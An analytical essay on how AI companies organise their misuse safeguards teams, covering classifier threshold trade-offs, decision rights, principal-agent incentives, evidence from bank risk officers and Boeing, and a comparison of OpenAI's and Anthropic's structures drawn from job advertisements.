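# Where misuse safeguards teams sit in AI company org charts and why it matters

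## What misuse safeguards teams do and what an org chart decides

Companies that offer AI models to the public set rules for their use and employ people to write and enforce them. Some staff write the rules, while others build software that detects forbidden requests, review what it flags, investigate the users responsible and close their accounts. Together these people make up the company's misuse safeguards team, even if the org chart divides them among several groups. Internet companies have long called this work trust and safety. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers' roles in technology, defines trust and safety as the detection of and response to abuse, exploitation, self-harm content and fraud. According to *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, part of the Trust and Safety Professional Association's curriculum, the core of such a team is policy, which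 sets the rules, and enforcement, which applies them. Engineers, data analysts, intelligence staff and lawyers support both.

The team's place in the company matters because the team depends on other people for nearly everything it does. Following one request is the easiest way to see this.

### The path of a harmful request

Over several days, a user might ask a chatbot when a local official leaves the office, which door the guards do not watch, and what kind of weapon would get past it.

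A company's usage policy is its published rules on what its models may be used for. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, terrorism, violence and weapons development among the uses that the maker of ChatGPT may prohibit. Someone then has to decide what novelists and historians may still ask for. OpenAI aims to allow factual, historical and preventive discussion of violence but leave out detailed operational instructions. People with titles like policy manager make these decisions. *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists duties that include drafting policy, designing tests of how the model performs against it and reading flagged conversations to find gaps. A policy writer therefore needs access to the model and to user data, as well as engineers and lawyers who will answer questions.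 Anthropic's safeguards staff also test the model with outside experts on the topics that the usage policy covers.

The model itself should refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to decline requests that could meaningfully enable violence and to notice warning signs that build up across a long conversation, since the three questions may each look harmless on their own. But researchers do the training. In *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms*, Anthropic makes an "alignment training team" responsible for the model's character and asks the head of policy to work closely with that team. Researchers also need information about misuse. The engineers Anthropic sought in *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* pass patterns of abuse to the researchers, who use them to harden models during training.

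A misuse classifier may catch an exchange whether or not the model refuses. The classifier is a separate model that scores prompts, outputs or accounts for likely violations. A score above a set level, the classifier threshold, triggers a block or a flag. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes the usual result as a warning or a blocked answer, with bans only for egregious behaviour.

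An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to set a threshold. Suppose 10 million conversations take place in a day and 100 of them concern real plans for violence. A classifier that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand produces about 10,090 flags, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99 but wrongly flag one innocent conversation in a hundred, producing about 100,000 flags. To catch the nine extra cases, the company would have to interrupt or read about 90,000 more innocent conversations.

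Classifiers also use computing power and slow the product down. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* describes a role that involves balancing classifier capacity, delay, false alarms and robustness during launches, staying within "overhead budgets", and managing exemptions for business customers. These trade-offs involve the other departments that run the models on the company's chips, manage its products and look after large accounts.

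A flag then goes to a human reviewer. At OpenAI, trained staff read it in context, with limited access to user information, and decide whether to act, escalate or dismiss. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), the analyst also reports gaps in the rules to the policy writers and the classifier's mistakes to engineers and data scientists. If nobody in engineering has time to act on those reports, the classifier keeps making the same mistakes.

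The would-be attacker's case looks serious, so an investigator takes it. OpenAI's job advertisement *Abuse Investigator* asked for at least 12 years' experience with violent or high-risk people, and for skill in SQL and Python, the languages investigators use to search user records. The investigator works with the policy, legal and integrity teams (integrity teams are the engineers who fight abuse), takes on-call shifts and briefs senior leaders. Much of the work is linking accounts because, as Anthropic wrote in an advertisement for an analyst on account abuse, "a ban that an actor can evade in five minutes isn't enforcement". Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) shows what investigations can find, covering OpenAI's bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Several of the account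 holders had used ChatGPT alongside social media accounts and other tools, so ChatGPT's own records showed only part of what they did.

The case ends with a ban, a referral, or both. OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Lawyers matter a good deal here because a referral discloses a user's private conversations. Bans raise legal questions too. In *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026), Anthropic expected the analyst to work with legal, privacy and public policy staff to develop appeal routes that satisfy the regulations on automated decisions.

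Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* gives the company's figures for the second half as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Users won roughly 3% of appeals in each period. That rate does not show how accurate the bans were, since most banned users never appealed and the company decided the appeals itself.

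### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team. Those managers set the team's goals, budget and headcount, decide pay and promotions, and usually decide who attends which meetings. In the example of the would-be attacker, the classifier engineer's manager chooses whether the engineer spends the next three months catching slow-building threats or reducing false alarms for business customers. Both projects are reasonable, and the manager can choose between them without overruling anyone on safety.

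Control over headcount is the most direct of these powers. *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It also cites interviews indicating that staff who review products for fairness and accountability had influence only as far as the organisation supported them.

A company can split a team's reporting line. Internal auditors, who check a company's own controls, have worked this way for years. IIA-Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Reporting Line* (2025), from the auditors' professional institute, recommends that the head of audit report "functionally" to a committee of the board and "administratively" to the chief executive. According to Open Exam Prep's *Core Workflows and Decision Points*, a study guide for the auditors' exam, functional reporting covers the audit plan,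 the budget, and the appointment, evaluation and removal of the head of audit, while administrative reporting covers office logistics, personnel administration and expenses.

Richard Chambers, who writes on internal auditing, thinks doubts about auditors' independence come from their administrative reporting line to an executive, especially when that executive is the chief financial officer. More than 80% of North American audit heads in a survey for 2021 reported functionally to an audit committee or its equivalent. If Chambers is right, that formal route to the board does not cancel the influence of the executive who manages the team day to day.

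### Advice, sign-off, veto and decision

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, and it need not follow the reporting line. An engineer's manager may set the engineer's pay but have no say over whether the company releases a model.

The consulting firm Bain divides decision-making into five roles: recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. In a product launch, a product manager might recommend a release date, and safeguards analysts might give input, which the manager should consider but doesn't have to follow. One or two executives must agree, one person decides, and engineers carry out the decision.

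The awkward role is "agree", which people at Bain have described in different ways. *Who Has the D?* (Rogers and Blenko, 2006) gives the role a veto, so a proposal cannot move forward until the objector and the recommender settle on a change or one of them takes the dispute to the decider. A later Bain brief on the same method removes the veto. People in this role, such as a safety executive, must give their view before the decision, and the recommender must try to satisfy them. If that fails, the recommender can take the proposal to the decider with the objection attached. Bain's *Decision Rights Tools* falls between the two, giving the role the power to delay a recommendation that needs more work.

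The decider can overrule the objector in every version, but the versions differ in what happens to the launch during the dispute. If the safeguards head holds a veto, the launch waits, whereas if they hold only a required sign-off of the newer kind, the launch keeps moving towards the decider and they have to win the argument before the launch date. Because launch dates in this industry are tight, whether the launch waits by default probably matters more than the formal right of appeal.

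Companies' descriptions of safeguards jobs are often hard to place on this scale. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, Product Risk* has the post-holder conduct safety reviews "to inform product launch", which is advice. The Anthropic programme manager who handles launches is to drive "go/no-go calls", which may or may not include making them. OpenAI's *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity* has an engineer scope abuse monitoring requirements for new products. A requirement sounds firmer than advice, but its force depends on who can waive it, which the advertisement leaves open. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* is more explicit, seeking someone able to "drive decisions across teams without formal authority". Job advertisements are weak evidence about power, since they describe the work a company wants done and do not grant authority, but these do suggest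 that persuasion makes up much of the job.

More sign-offs would not automatically mean more safety. Bain's brief includes a medical device company whose regulatory staff had to approve marketing brochures and ended up ruling on the colours, until the company limited them to the text covered by law. A bank that had required approval for every mailing wrote guidelines and then required approval only for mailings that fell outside them. A safeguards team with a say over every small product change would face the same problem, and colleagues would learn to find ways to avoid it. Written decision rights also fall out of use, and an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes the charts companies use to record them as turning into "static, neglected spreadsheets".

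### One team or many

Before deciding whom its safeguards staff report to, a company has to decide whether they form one team. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* calls this the first decision a company typically makes and describes two models.

In the centralised model, a single team under one head owns both policy and enforcement, and advises product teams while they are still designing. TSPA credits this model with consistent rules across products and clear accountability, because one person is responsible for all of the work. That person may also get a "seat at the table" among the executives, as an independent voice for users. Because the team is separate, however, colleagues may see it as a cost and an obstacle to growth. If relations sour, product managers may leave the team out of early conversations about new services.

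In the dispersed model, safety staff work inside each business unit and report to its head. TSPA considers the main advantage to be that they learn of new features early and can shape them. But safety practices may diverge between units. TSPA gives the example of a company whose services each build their own way to report abuse, with separate reviewers who never talk to one another and reach contradictory outcomes. Safety staff also have a reason to go along with their unit head's plans for growth, since they report to that person.

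Most large technology companies have chosen a centralised team, according to TSPA, though hybrids exist, especially where one company runs several very large services. A central team can divide itself by function (engineering, operations, policy), by product, or by type of abuse, such as child safety or spam. TSPA adds that it matters whether the team's head reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel.

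These are practitioners' judgements, and TSPA offers no measurements for them, but they are easy to check against the would-be attacker's case. In a dispersed company, the chatbot's safety staff might ban the user, who could then carry on through the service for software developers, where different staff keep different records. In a centralised company, the ban would more likely cover both services. But the central team might not learn until a week before launch that the chatbot would soon remember past conversations, which changes what a slow-building threat looks like and what the classifier needs to read.

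Safeguards staff seem to need to be close to the product for some of their work and distant from it for the rest. Being close gets them data, engineers and early notice, while distance makes it easier to tell a senior colleague that a release should wait. The placement that makes safeguards effective may therefore differ from the one that lets the people who run them stop a launch.

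## How a reporting line changes incentives, and what studies have measured

A manager's own incentives can decide which classifier threshold looks best. The figures in the example that follows are invented.

### What a threshold costs, and who feels it

Suppose users hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 1,000 of those conversations violate the usage policy. Engineers offer two settings for the misuse classifier.

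| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | Legitimate conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (low threshold) | 900 (90%) | 100 | about 50,000 (0.5%) |
| Loose (high threshold) | 700 (70%) | 300 | about 5,000 (0.05%) |

The strict setting catches 200 more violations and blocks about 45,000 more legitimate conversations, or about 225 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. It is therefore worth using only if a missed violation does more than 225 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Help with an attack easily meets that threshold, but a crude insult falls far below it.

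Suppose a missed violation does 500 times as much harm as a wrongful block, counting everyone affected. The strict setting then prevents harm equal to 100,000 wrongful blocks and adds 45,000 wrongful blocks. But suppose the manager choosing the setting bears all the harm from wrongful blocks and only a quarter of the harm from missed violations, because the rest falls on strangers or other departments. This manager counts a missed violation as 125 wrongful blocks and prefers the loose setting. The manager would choose the strict setting only if the true ratio were above 900, so at any ratio between 225 and 900, even a manager who is honest and calculates correctly picks the setting that is worse overall.

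The bias can also run the other way. A safety executive who takes the blame for every incident, and never hears from the people the classifier wrongly blocked, might feel all of the harm from violations but only a quarter of the harm from wrongful blocks. That executive would choose the strict setting at a ratio as low as 56 and turn away nurses, novelists and security researchers to stop violations that did little damage. Moving a safeguards team out of a product group may therefore replace a bias toward leniency with a bias toward strictness.

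Product managers have a practical reason to give more weight to wrongful blocks than to prevented harms. A wrongful block shows up on a product dashboard within hours, as conversations end early, users complain and business customers call their account managers. A prevented harm leaves nothing to record, because the user goes away and nobody learns what they would have done.

Even the violations that did take place are hard to count. In the invented case, a reviewer who read 10,000 conversations at random would expect to find one violation. Reviewers would have to read a million to find 100, enough for a rough estimate of what the classifier misses. Wrongful blocks are much easier to count, because under the strict setting about 98 of every 100 blocked conversations are legitimate, so a few hundred blocked conversations make a decent sample. Reviewers can save effort by reading only conversations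 that scored just below the threshold, but they will then miss the kinds of abuse that the classifier does not recognise at all.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out economists' standard account of what happens to work that is hard to measure. It models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. The opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers.

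With two tasks, the model is short enough to write out. The worker puts effort $t_1$ and $t_2$ into the tasks. The employer sees only a noisy signal of each, with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ on the signals. The employer chooses the bonus rates to make this total as large as possible:

$$B(t_1,t_2) - C(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,(\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2)$$

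Here $B$ is the benefit of the work, $C$ is the pay needed to compensate the worker for the effort, and $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk. The last term is the extra pay needed to compensate the worker for having pay that depends on luck. If the second task is very hard to measure, $\sigma_2^2$ is large and a substantial bonus for it is too expensive, so $\alpha_2$ has to be small.

Because $C$ depends only on total effort, an hour of work is equally burdensome on either task, so the worker spends it where the bonus is higher. If a unit of effort on either task moves that task's signal by the same amount, and $\alpha_1$ is even slightly higher than $\alpha_2$, the worker puts no effort into the second task. An employer who cares about both tasks therefore has to weaken the bonus for the task that is easy to measure. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, which leaves the worker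 no financial reason to neglect either task.

For a chatbot, growth in usage is the easily measured task and preventing abuse is the hard-to-measure one. The model predicts that a product group with large rewards for growth will do less abuse prevention than its leaders want, even if every one of them sincerely asks for it, because workers in the model divide their effort according to rewards and not requests.

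As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker ones. This is a fair argument for a safeguards team whose goals and bonuses do not depend on growth. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that where performance is hard to measure, it can make sense to use rules instead of rewards and restrict what people may do. They explain much of the rigidity of bureaucracies this way. One such rule would be that no product manager may loosen a threshold alone.

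Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of separate jobs assumes that an employer can divide work into small tasks and group them at will. They concede that maintaining quality and producing output cannot always be separated, and a classifier threshold is one case where they can't be. One team can build the classifier and another can grow the product, but somebody has to choose the threshold, which affects both how much misuse the classifier misses and how much legitimate use it blocks. Their model supports separating the jobs but doesn't settle who should make that choice.

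It also leaves out motives other than pay and effort. Many people take safeguards jobs because they care about preventing abuse, and they may work hard at it regardless of how bonuses are set. Better measurement would also weaken the argument. A company that regularly hired outsiders to attack its safeguards, and published the attacks' success rate on the same dashboard as usage, would have less need to separate the jobs.

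### What staff in technology companies report

Researchers have interviewed people in related work, mostly called responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency and accountability as well as safety. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews and watched about 40 hours of talks and workshops. Most interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Some belonged to trust and safety or civic integrity teams, so the sample overlaps with misuse safeguards work.

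The interviewees reported that engineers and product managers said they were happy to help, but the recommendations were often not adopted. Ali and colleagues trace this to three features of the companies. Power centred on product launches, so anything that might delay one was at risk of being dropped. Managers rewarded staff using metrics tied to frequent product releases, and the results of ethics work were hard to quantify. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that staff kept losing the contacts and knowledge they depended on.

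The complaint about metrics is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. The complaint about reorganisations suggests that moving a safeguards team to fix it could also do harm, because staff with little formal authority rely on relationships, and a move breaks some of them. Where formal support was missing, individuals pressed their concerns at some risk to their careers, and Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

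A small sample of volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. The interviewer contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or less willing because they had more to lose. The study also did not compare staff under different reporting lines. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Many auditors work outside the company they audit, which suggests that independence alone does not get recommendations adopted.

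Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners more directly about structure. They interviewed people at major companies that build or use AI to learn which arrangements helped or hindered their work and which they would like in future. The answers are informed opinions about what would work. Testing them would require measuring harm at companies that adopted the preferred structures and comparing it with harm at companies that didn't.

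Product managers have had less attention from researchers. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combines a survey of product managers with interviews about how they handle generative AI. The managers described pressure to move fast and incentives that favour shipping. Those at companies with written responsible AI principles were more likely to take each of the precautions in the survey. Their odds of doing so were between 1.83 times as high, for data privacy, and 7.06 times as high, for responsible AI training. The difference in probability is smaller than these ratios suggest. If 20% of managers at companies without principles had done the training, odds seven times as high would mean that about 64% of managers at companies with them had done it, roughly three times the share.

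Even so, the association probably overstates what principles do. A company that writes them is also likely to run the training, and both may come from leaders who already cared. The managers' accounts do suggest that leadership matters, and one said "Leaders set the tone". If so, a product group with a committed head could run better safeguards than a safety organisation under an indifferent chief executive.

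Unclear ownership causes a different problem. In the interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance and expected another department to handle it, especially the documentation. Leaving compliance work with no owner is worse than sharing it, and even sharing has a drawback in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which concerns individual workers. In that model, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same small task, because both then carry the risk of bad luck on it and the employer has to compensate both.

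In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng and Balayn (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies from six years, all of which drew on practitioners through interviews, surveys, workshops, ethnographies or similar methods. They found that uneven organisational support was still a barrier. Research of this kind is good for explaining how a recommendation gets lost between two teams, but it cannot easily measure how much more abuse gets through when a safeguards head reports to a product chief, because practitioners rarely know that themselves.

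### Banks and their risk officers

Banking provides more solid data, because listed banks describe their governance in public filings and their stock prices show how badly a crisis hurt them. Banks make visible profits every quarter and occasionally suffer enormous losses. Many employ a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank and may have to argue against profitable business.

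Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, come closest to testing the effect of a reporting line. They compared the 2006 governance data of 372 US banks with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had data on whom the risk officer reported to for only 85 of the larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average over those 18 months.

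Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, after adjustment for size, capital, loans and other characteristics. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Return on equity showed the same pattern. Having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to returns by itself. Aebi and colleagues conclude that a chief executive pursuing growth may neglect a risk officer's concerns, and they recommend that the chief executive and the risk officer both report to the board. They add that this may somewhat reduce a bank's performance in normal years.

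These are large effects, but they come from very few banks. Seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two very bad performers among the six could account for much of the result.

The remaining 72 banks, which had no chief risk officer or had one with some other reporting line, did better than the six. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, usually under the chief financial officer. The chief financial officer also answers to the growth-minded chief executive, so if the chief executive's influence were the whole explanation, the 72 should have done about as badly as the six.

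Cautious banks may also choose independent reporting lines, so caution could explain both the structure and the smaller losses. The governance data come from before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the structures, but Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid statistical instrument to rule out hidden causes such as a cautious culture. Banks that suffered in the 1998 financial crisis tended to suffer again in 2007, which suggests lasting differences in culture, so the researchers also controlled for each bank's 1998 performance. The results for both reporting lines held in the 75 banks old enough to include.

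Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, use a better sample but study a different question. They scored 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007, every year from 1994 to 2009. Four parts of the score cover the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. Two more cover whether the board's risk committee has an independent member with financial experience and whether it meets more often than average. The score measures the standing of risk management within the bank and does not include the reporting line.

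Ellul and Yerramilli found that a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on its risk managers' standing before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. They measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's worst 5% of trading days, which was 4.7% in a typical year.

Over the longer period, they also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any culture that stays constant. In that comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 13% lower tail risk, or a worst-day loss of roughly 4.1% instead of 4.7%. This estimate is much more modest than the 24 points Aebi and colleagues reported, and more believable.

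Ellul and Yerramilli's data also support the worry that careful firms both take fewer risks and give their risk staff more power. Banks with heavy losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli think this suggests that a bank's business model shapes both its risk-taking and the power of its risk staff. Comparing the same bank over time does not separate cause from coincidence if, say, a newly cautious chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. After further tests, including one that used changes at similar banks to predict changes in each bank's score, they think shifting attitudes to risk could not fully explain the results, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause.

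In *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, a review of this research, Ellul (2015) argues that a formal role is not enough either if the risk manager lacks real power in the organisation. The review gives the example of David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime and other risky loans but could not restrain the managers.

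### When the law required a risk officer

In a cleaner test, firms that had not chosen the structure would be required to adopt it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, came close to creating such a test. The act and its rules required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The officer had to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, much like the split reporting line that internal auditors use.

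*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares the change in risk at banks that the law required to adopt risk oversight functions with the change at banks of similar size that already had them. If these functions reduced risk, it should have fallen more at the newly compliant banks.

After the law passed, the day-to-day volatility of bank shares fell both at the 14 banks that had to create a risk committee and at the 38 that already had one, but it fell no further at the 14. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, also showed no effect. Having to appoint a risk officer was associated with an estimated rise in volatility equal to 23% of the typical level. But only four banks had to appoint one, and the result was not statistically significant without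 the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, so it is too weak to show that risk officers make banks riskier.

The study tests whether a bank has these structures but does not test the reporting line, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from the banks' filings whether each officer really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. They also say they cannot judge whether a bank that freely chooses a risk committee becomes safer. One of their explanations for the result is that banks filled the posts but gave the people in them no power. If so, the result fits well with Ellul and Yerramilli, whose score depends heavily on pay and rank, and gives some reason to doubt that drawing a new line on an org chart will change what a company does.

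Some researchers think risk officers can increase the risks they are meant to control. Many banks appointed them around the turn of the century, and the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons. Risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and the new derivatives seemed to offer a way to do that. The appointments may also have led to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards. The equivalent in an AI company would be a product team that, in good faith, releases a feature sooner because safeguards staff are there to catch the problems.

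Others doubt that lower risk is the right thing to look for. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, argue that a well-run committee can be valuable even if the bank takes as much risk as before, and they find that setting one up does not reduce risk on average. Ellul makes the related point that the board decides how much risk to accept, while the risk staff check that the bank stays within that limit. An independent safeguards team with that job would tell the company's leaders accurately how much abuse was getting through, and would apply the loose threshold if they still preferred it after seeing the figures.

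The comparison with AI companies has other limits. A bank's worst losses fall largely on the bank and its shareholders, so executives have a selfish reason to listen to a risk officer. Much of the harm from AI misuse falls on people who have never dealt with the company, which makes an independent voice more necessary but gives the chief executive less reason to listen to it. The jobs also differ, because a bank's risk officer mostly measures, reports and sets limits, while safeguards staff also build and run software inside the product. Distance from the business therefore probably hampers safeguards staff more.

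Nobody could repeat the bank studies on safeguards teams today, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, they reorganise frequently, and researchers have no common measure of harm from misuse to use in place of share price.

### Boeing moves its engineers

Boeing changed its engineers' reporting line after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The engineers had reported mainly to the leaders of their aircraft programmes, who also had to meet budgets and delivery dates. In September 2019 the company announced that engineers throughout the business would instead report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation whose head reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board.

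Boeing was trying to solve a problem similar to the one a safeguards team faces inside a product group. Nobody can measure what the new reporting lines achieved, though, because Boeing changed its board committees, safety reporting and engineering management at about the same time, and then the pandemic cut demand for aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. That was a failure of factory work and its supervision, so it is weak evidence about whether design engineers had become freer to object. It does show that a company can reform one reporting line while a serious hazard develops elsewhere.

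In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required after the crashes reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company, and employees who doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. The panel also examined the position of Boeing employees who check designs on behalf of the aviation regulator, and who may have to tell their own employer that an aircraft does not comply. Boeing had restructured the management of this group too. The panel judged that the change left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, and made the group's independence clearer to everyone else. But managers could still retaliate when they set salaries and ranked employees for furlough.

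## Where AI companies place this work now

OpenAI divides its misuse safeguards work among at least six departments, while Anthropic puts most of the same work in one organisation, called Safeguards. The evidence comes mostly from job advertisements, company statements and news reports of internal memos. Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have their own arrangements, which may not resemble either of these.

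In the table, "not stated" means that the advertisement or announcement behind the entry names no executive. The company may have named one elsewhere.

| Company | Work | Where it sits | Head, and executive above | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy | Product Policy | Not stated | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Rules for how models respond | Model Policy, in Safety Systems | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese, VP of Research and Safety | July and August 2026 |
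| OpenAI | Misuse classifiers, protections for launches | Integrity, in Applied AI Engineering | Not stated | 3 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Account abuse, fraud, review of outside developers' apps | Trust & Safety | Not stated | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Abuse investigations, threat intelligence | Intelligence & Investigations | William McCants (undated profile); executive above not stated | July 2026 |
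| OpenAI | Threat intelligence on attackers | Security | Not stated | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Usage policy | Safeguards | Not stated | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Misuse classifiers | Safeguards, with the Safeguards Research Team | Mrinank Sharma led the research team; head of Safeguards not stated | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Abuse monitoring and enforcement | Safeguards | Not stated | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence | Safeguards | Not stated | 2025 |

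### OpenAI's six departments

When a user asks ChatGPT a series of questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, rules from two OpenAI departments apply. One is Safety Systems, where a team called Model Policy decides how the models should respond. *Model Policy Manager*, an OpenAI job advertisement from August 2026, sought a specialist to distinguish legitimate biology from information that could help someone cause harm. The specialist would also build a detailed classification of chemical and biological risks for use in training data, tests and monitoring systems.

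OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*, from September 2026, makes the Product Policy team responsible for developing, implementing, enforcing and communicating the usage policy for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service for software developers. That policy governs what a user may do, while a separate set of rules governs what the model does when asked. The two could easily conflict. If a vaccine laboratory complied with the usage policy, the model might still refuse its request, and two departments would then have to agree on which rule to change.

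It is unclear whether Product Policy at OpenAI reports to a product executive. OpenAI's careers site lists it as a department, but a July advertisement on an investor's job board, OpenAI's *Product Policy* (2026), appears under "Product". That may just be the board's category for the type of job.

The classifier that scores the pathogen questions probably comes from the Integrity team. An OpenAI advertisement online on 3 December 2026 describes harm detection as the core technical duty of the team's "protection scientists", who build, test and maintain classifiers and other detection systems. The team covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, violence and misuse by states, and it prepares the protections that new products and models need at launch. OpenAI's *TLM, Integrity*, an advertisement for an engineering manager, places the team in Applied Engineering, the group that launched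 ChatGPT and its Deep Research tool. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations* places another group, Applied Foundations, between Integrity and Applied Engineering. Applied Foundations also deals with financial abuse and large-scale attacks.

At OpenAI, the people who measure what the classifiers miss and whom they wrongly block work in Applied, the same engineering organisation as the people who build the product. This is the placement in which a manager is most likely to feel wrongful blocks more keenly than missed violations. The job advertisements don't specify who approves a classifier threshold, so it could be a senior person outside Applied. But OpenAI expects protection scientists to make trade-offs based on evidence, risk and "available capacity", and their managers largely control that capacity.

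Integrity may not build all of OpenAI's classifiers. In November 2026, OpenAI's catalogue of research notes, *Research and releases*, included a note on monitors that read a model's internal activity and help interrupt forbidden behaviour as it happens. OpenAI trains and deploys these monitors, but the catalogue does not list the department responsible.

If the user appeals, or a business customer asks why the model keeps refusing its biologists' requests, the case may go to trust and safety staff. In early 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Content Integrity Analyst* to apply the usage policy to complicated cases, advise customers and handle urgent escalations. The role was in Trust & Safety Operations, which OpenAI then placed "within the Support organization", alongside the staff who help customers. By October, OpenAI's advertisement for a *Platform Operations Program Manager* listed Trust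 & Safety as the department.

The October job is to manage the process by which outside developers submit apps and plugins, from review to launch, appeals and monitoring. OpenAI wants the manager to make the process easier for developers while protecting users, "balancing speed to launch with user trust". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict less effort on protecting users if the manager's bonus depended heavily on the number of launches.

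OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations department handles users who find new ways around the classifier. The duties in OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*, from June 2026, include investigating activity that existing safeguards do not cover and turning the findings into new detection methods. The investigators also build their own simple software tools, which should make them less dependent on engineers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, from July, describes a second group in the department that studies emerging threats and real-world events to inform decisions on products, safety and policy.

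OpenAI has another threat intelligence team in its Security department. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, from September 2026, assigns that team to disrupt adversaries who try to compromise the company's systems "or misuse our models". Protecting the company's systems is ordinary corporate security, but disrupting misuse of its models overlaps with the work of Intelligence & Investigations. A hacking group that attacked OpenAI while using ChatGPT to write malicious code would concern both teams. They might bring more expertise to the case by sharing it, or each might assume that the other had taken it.

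Fixing a single gap in the pathogen case could therefore take four departments. An investigator finds the new phrasing, an Integrity engineer adjusts the classifier, a Model Policy specialist changes the taxonomy, and Product Policy decides whether the usage policy already covers it. If any of them disagree about the priority, they have to take the dispute to a manager they share. None of the advertisements mentions one person in charge of all this work, and the lowest shared manager may be Sam Altman, the chief executive.

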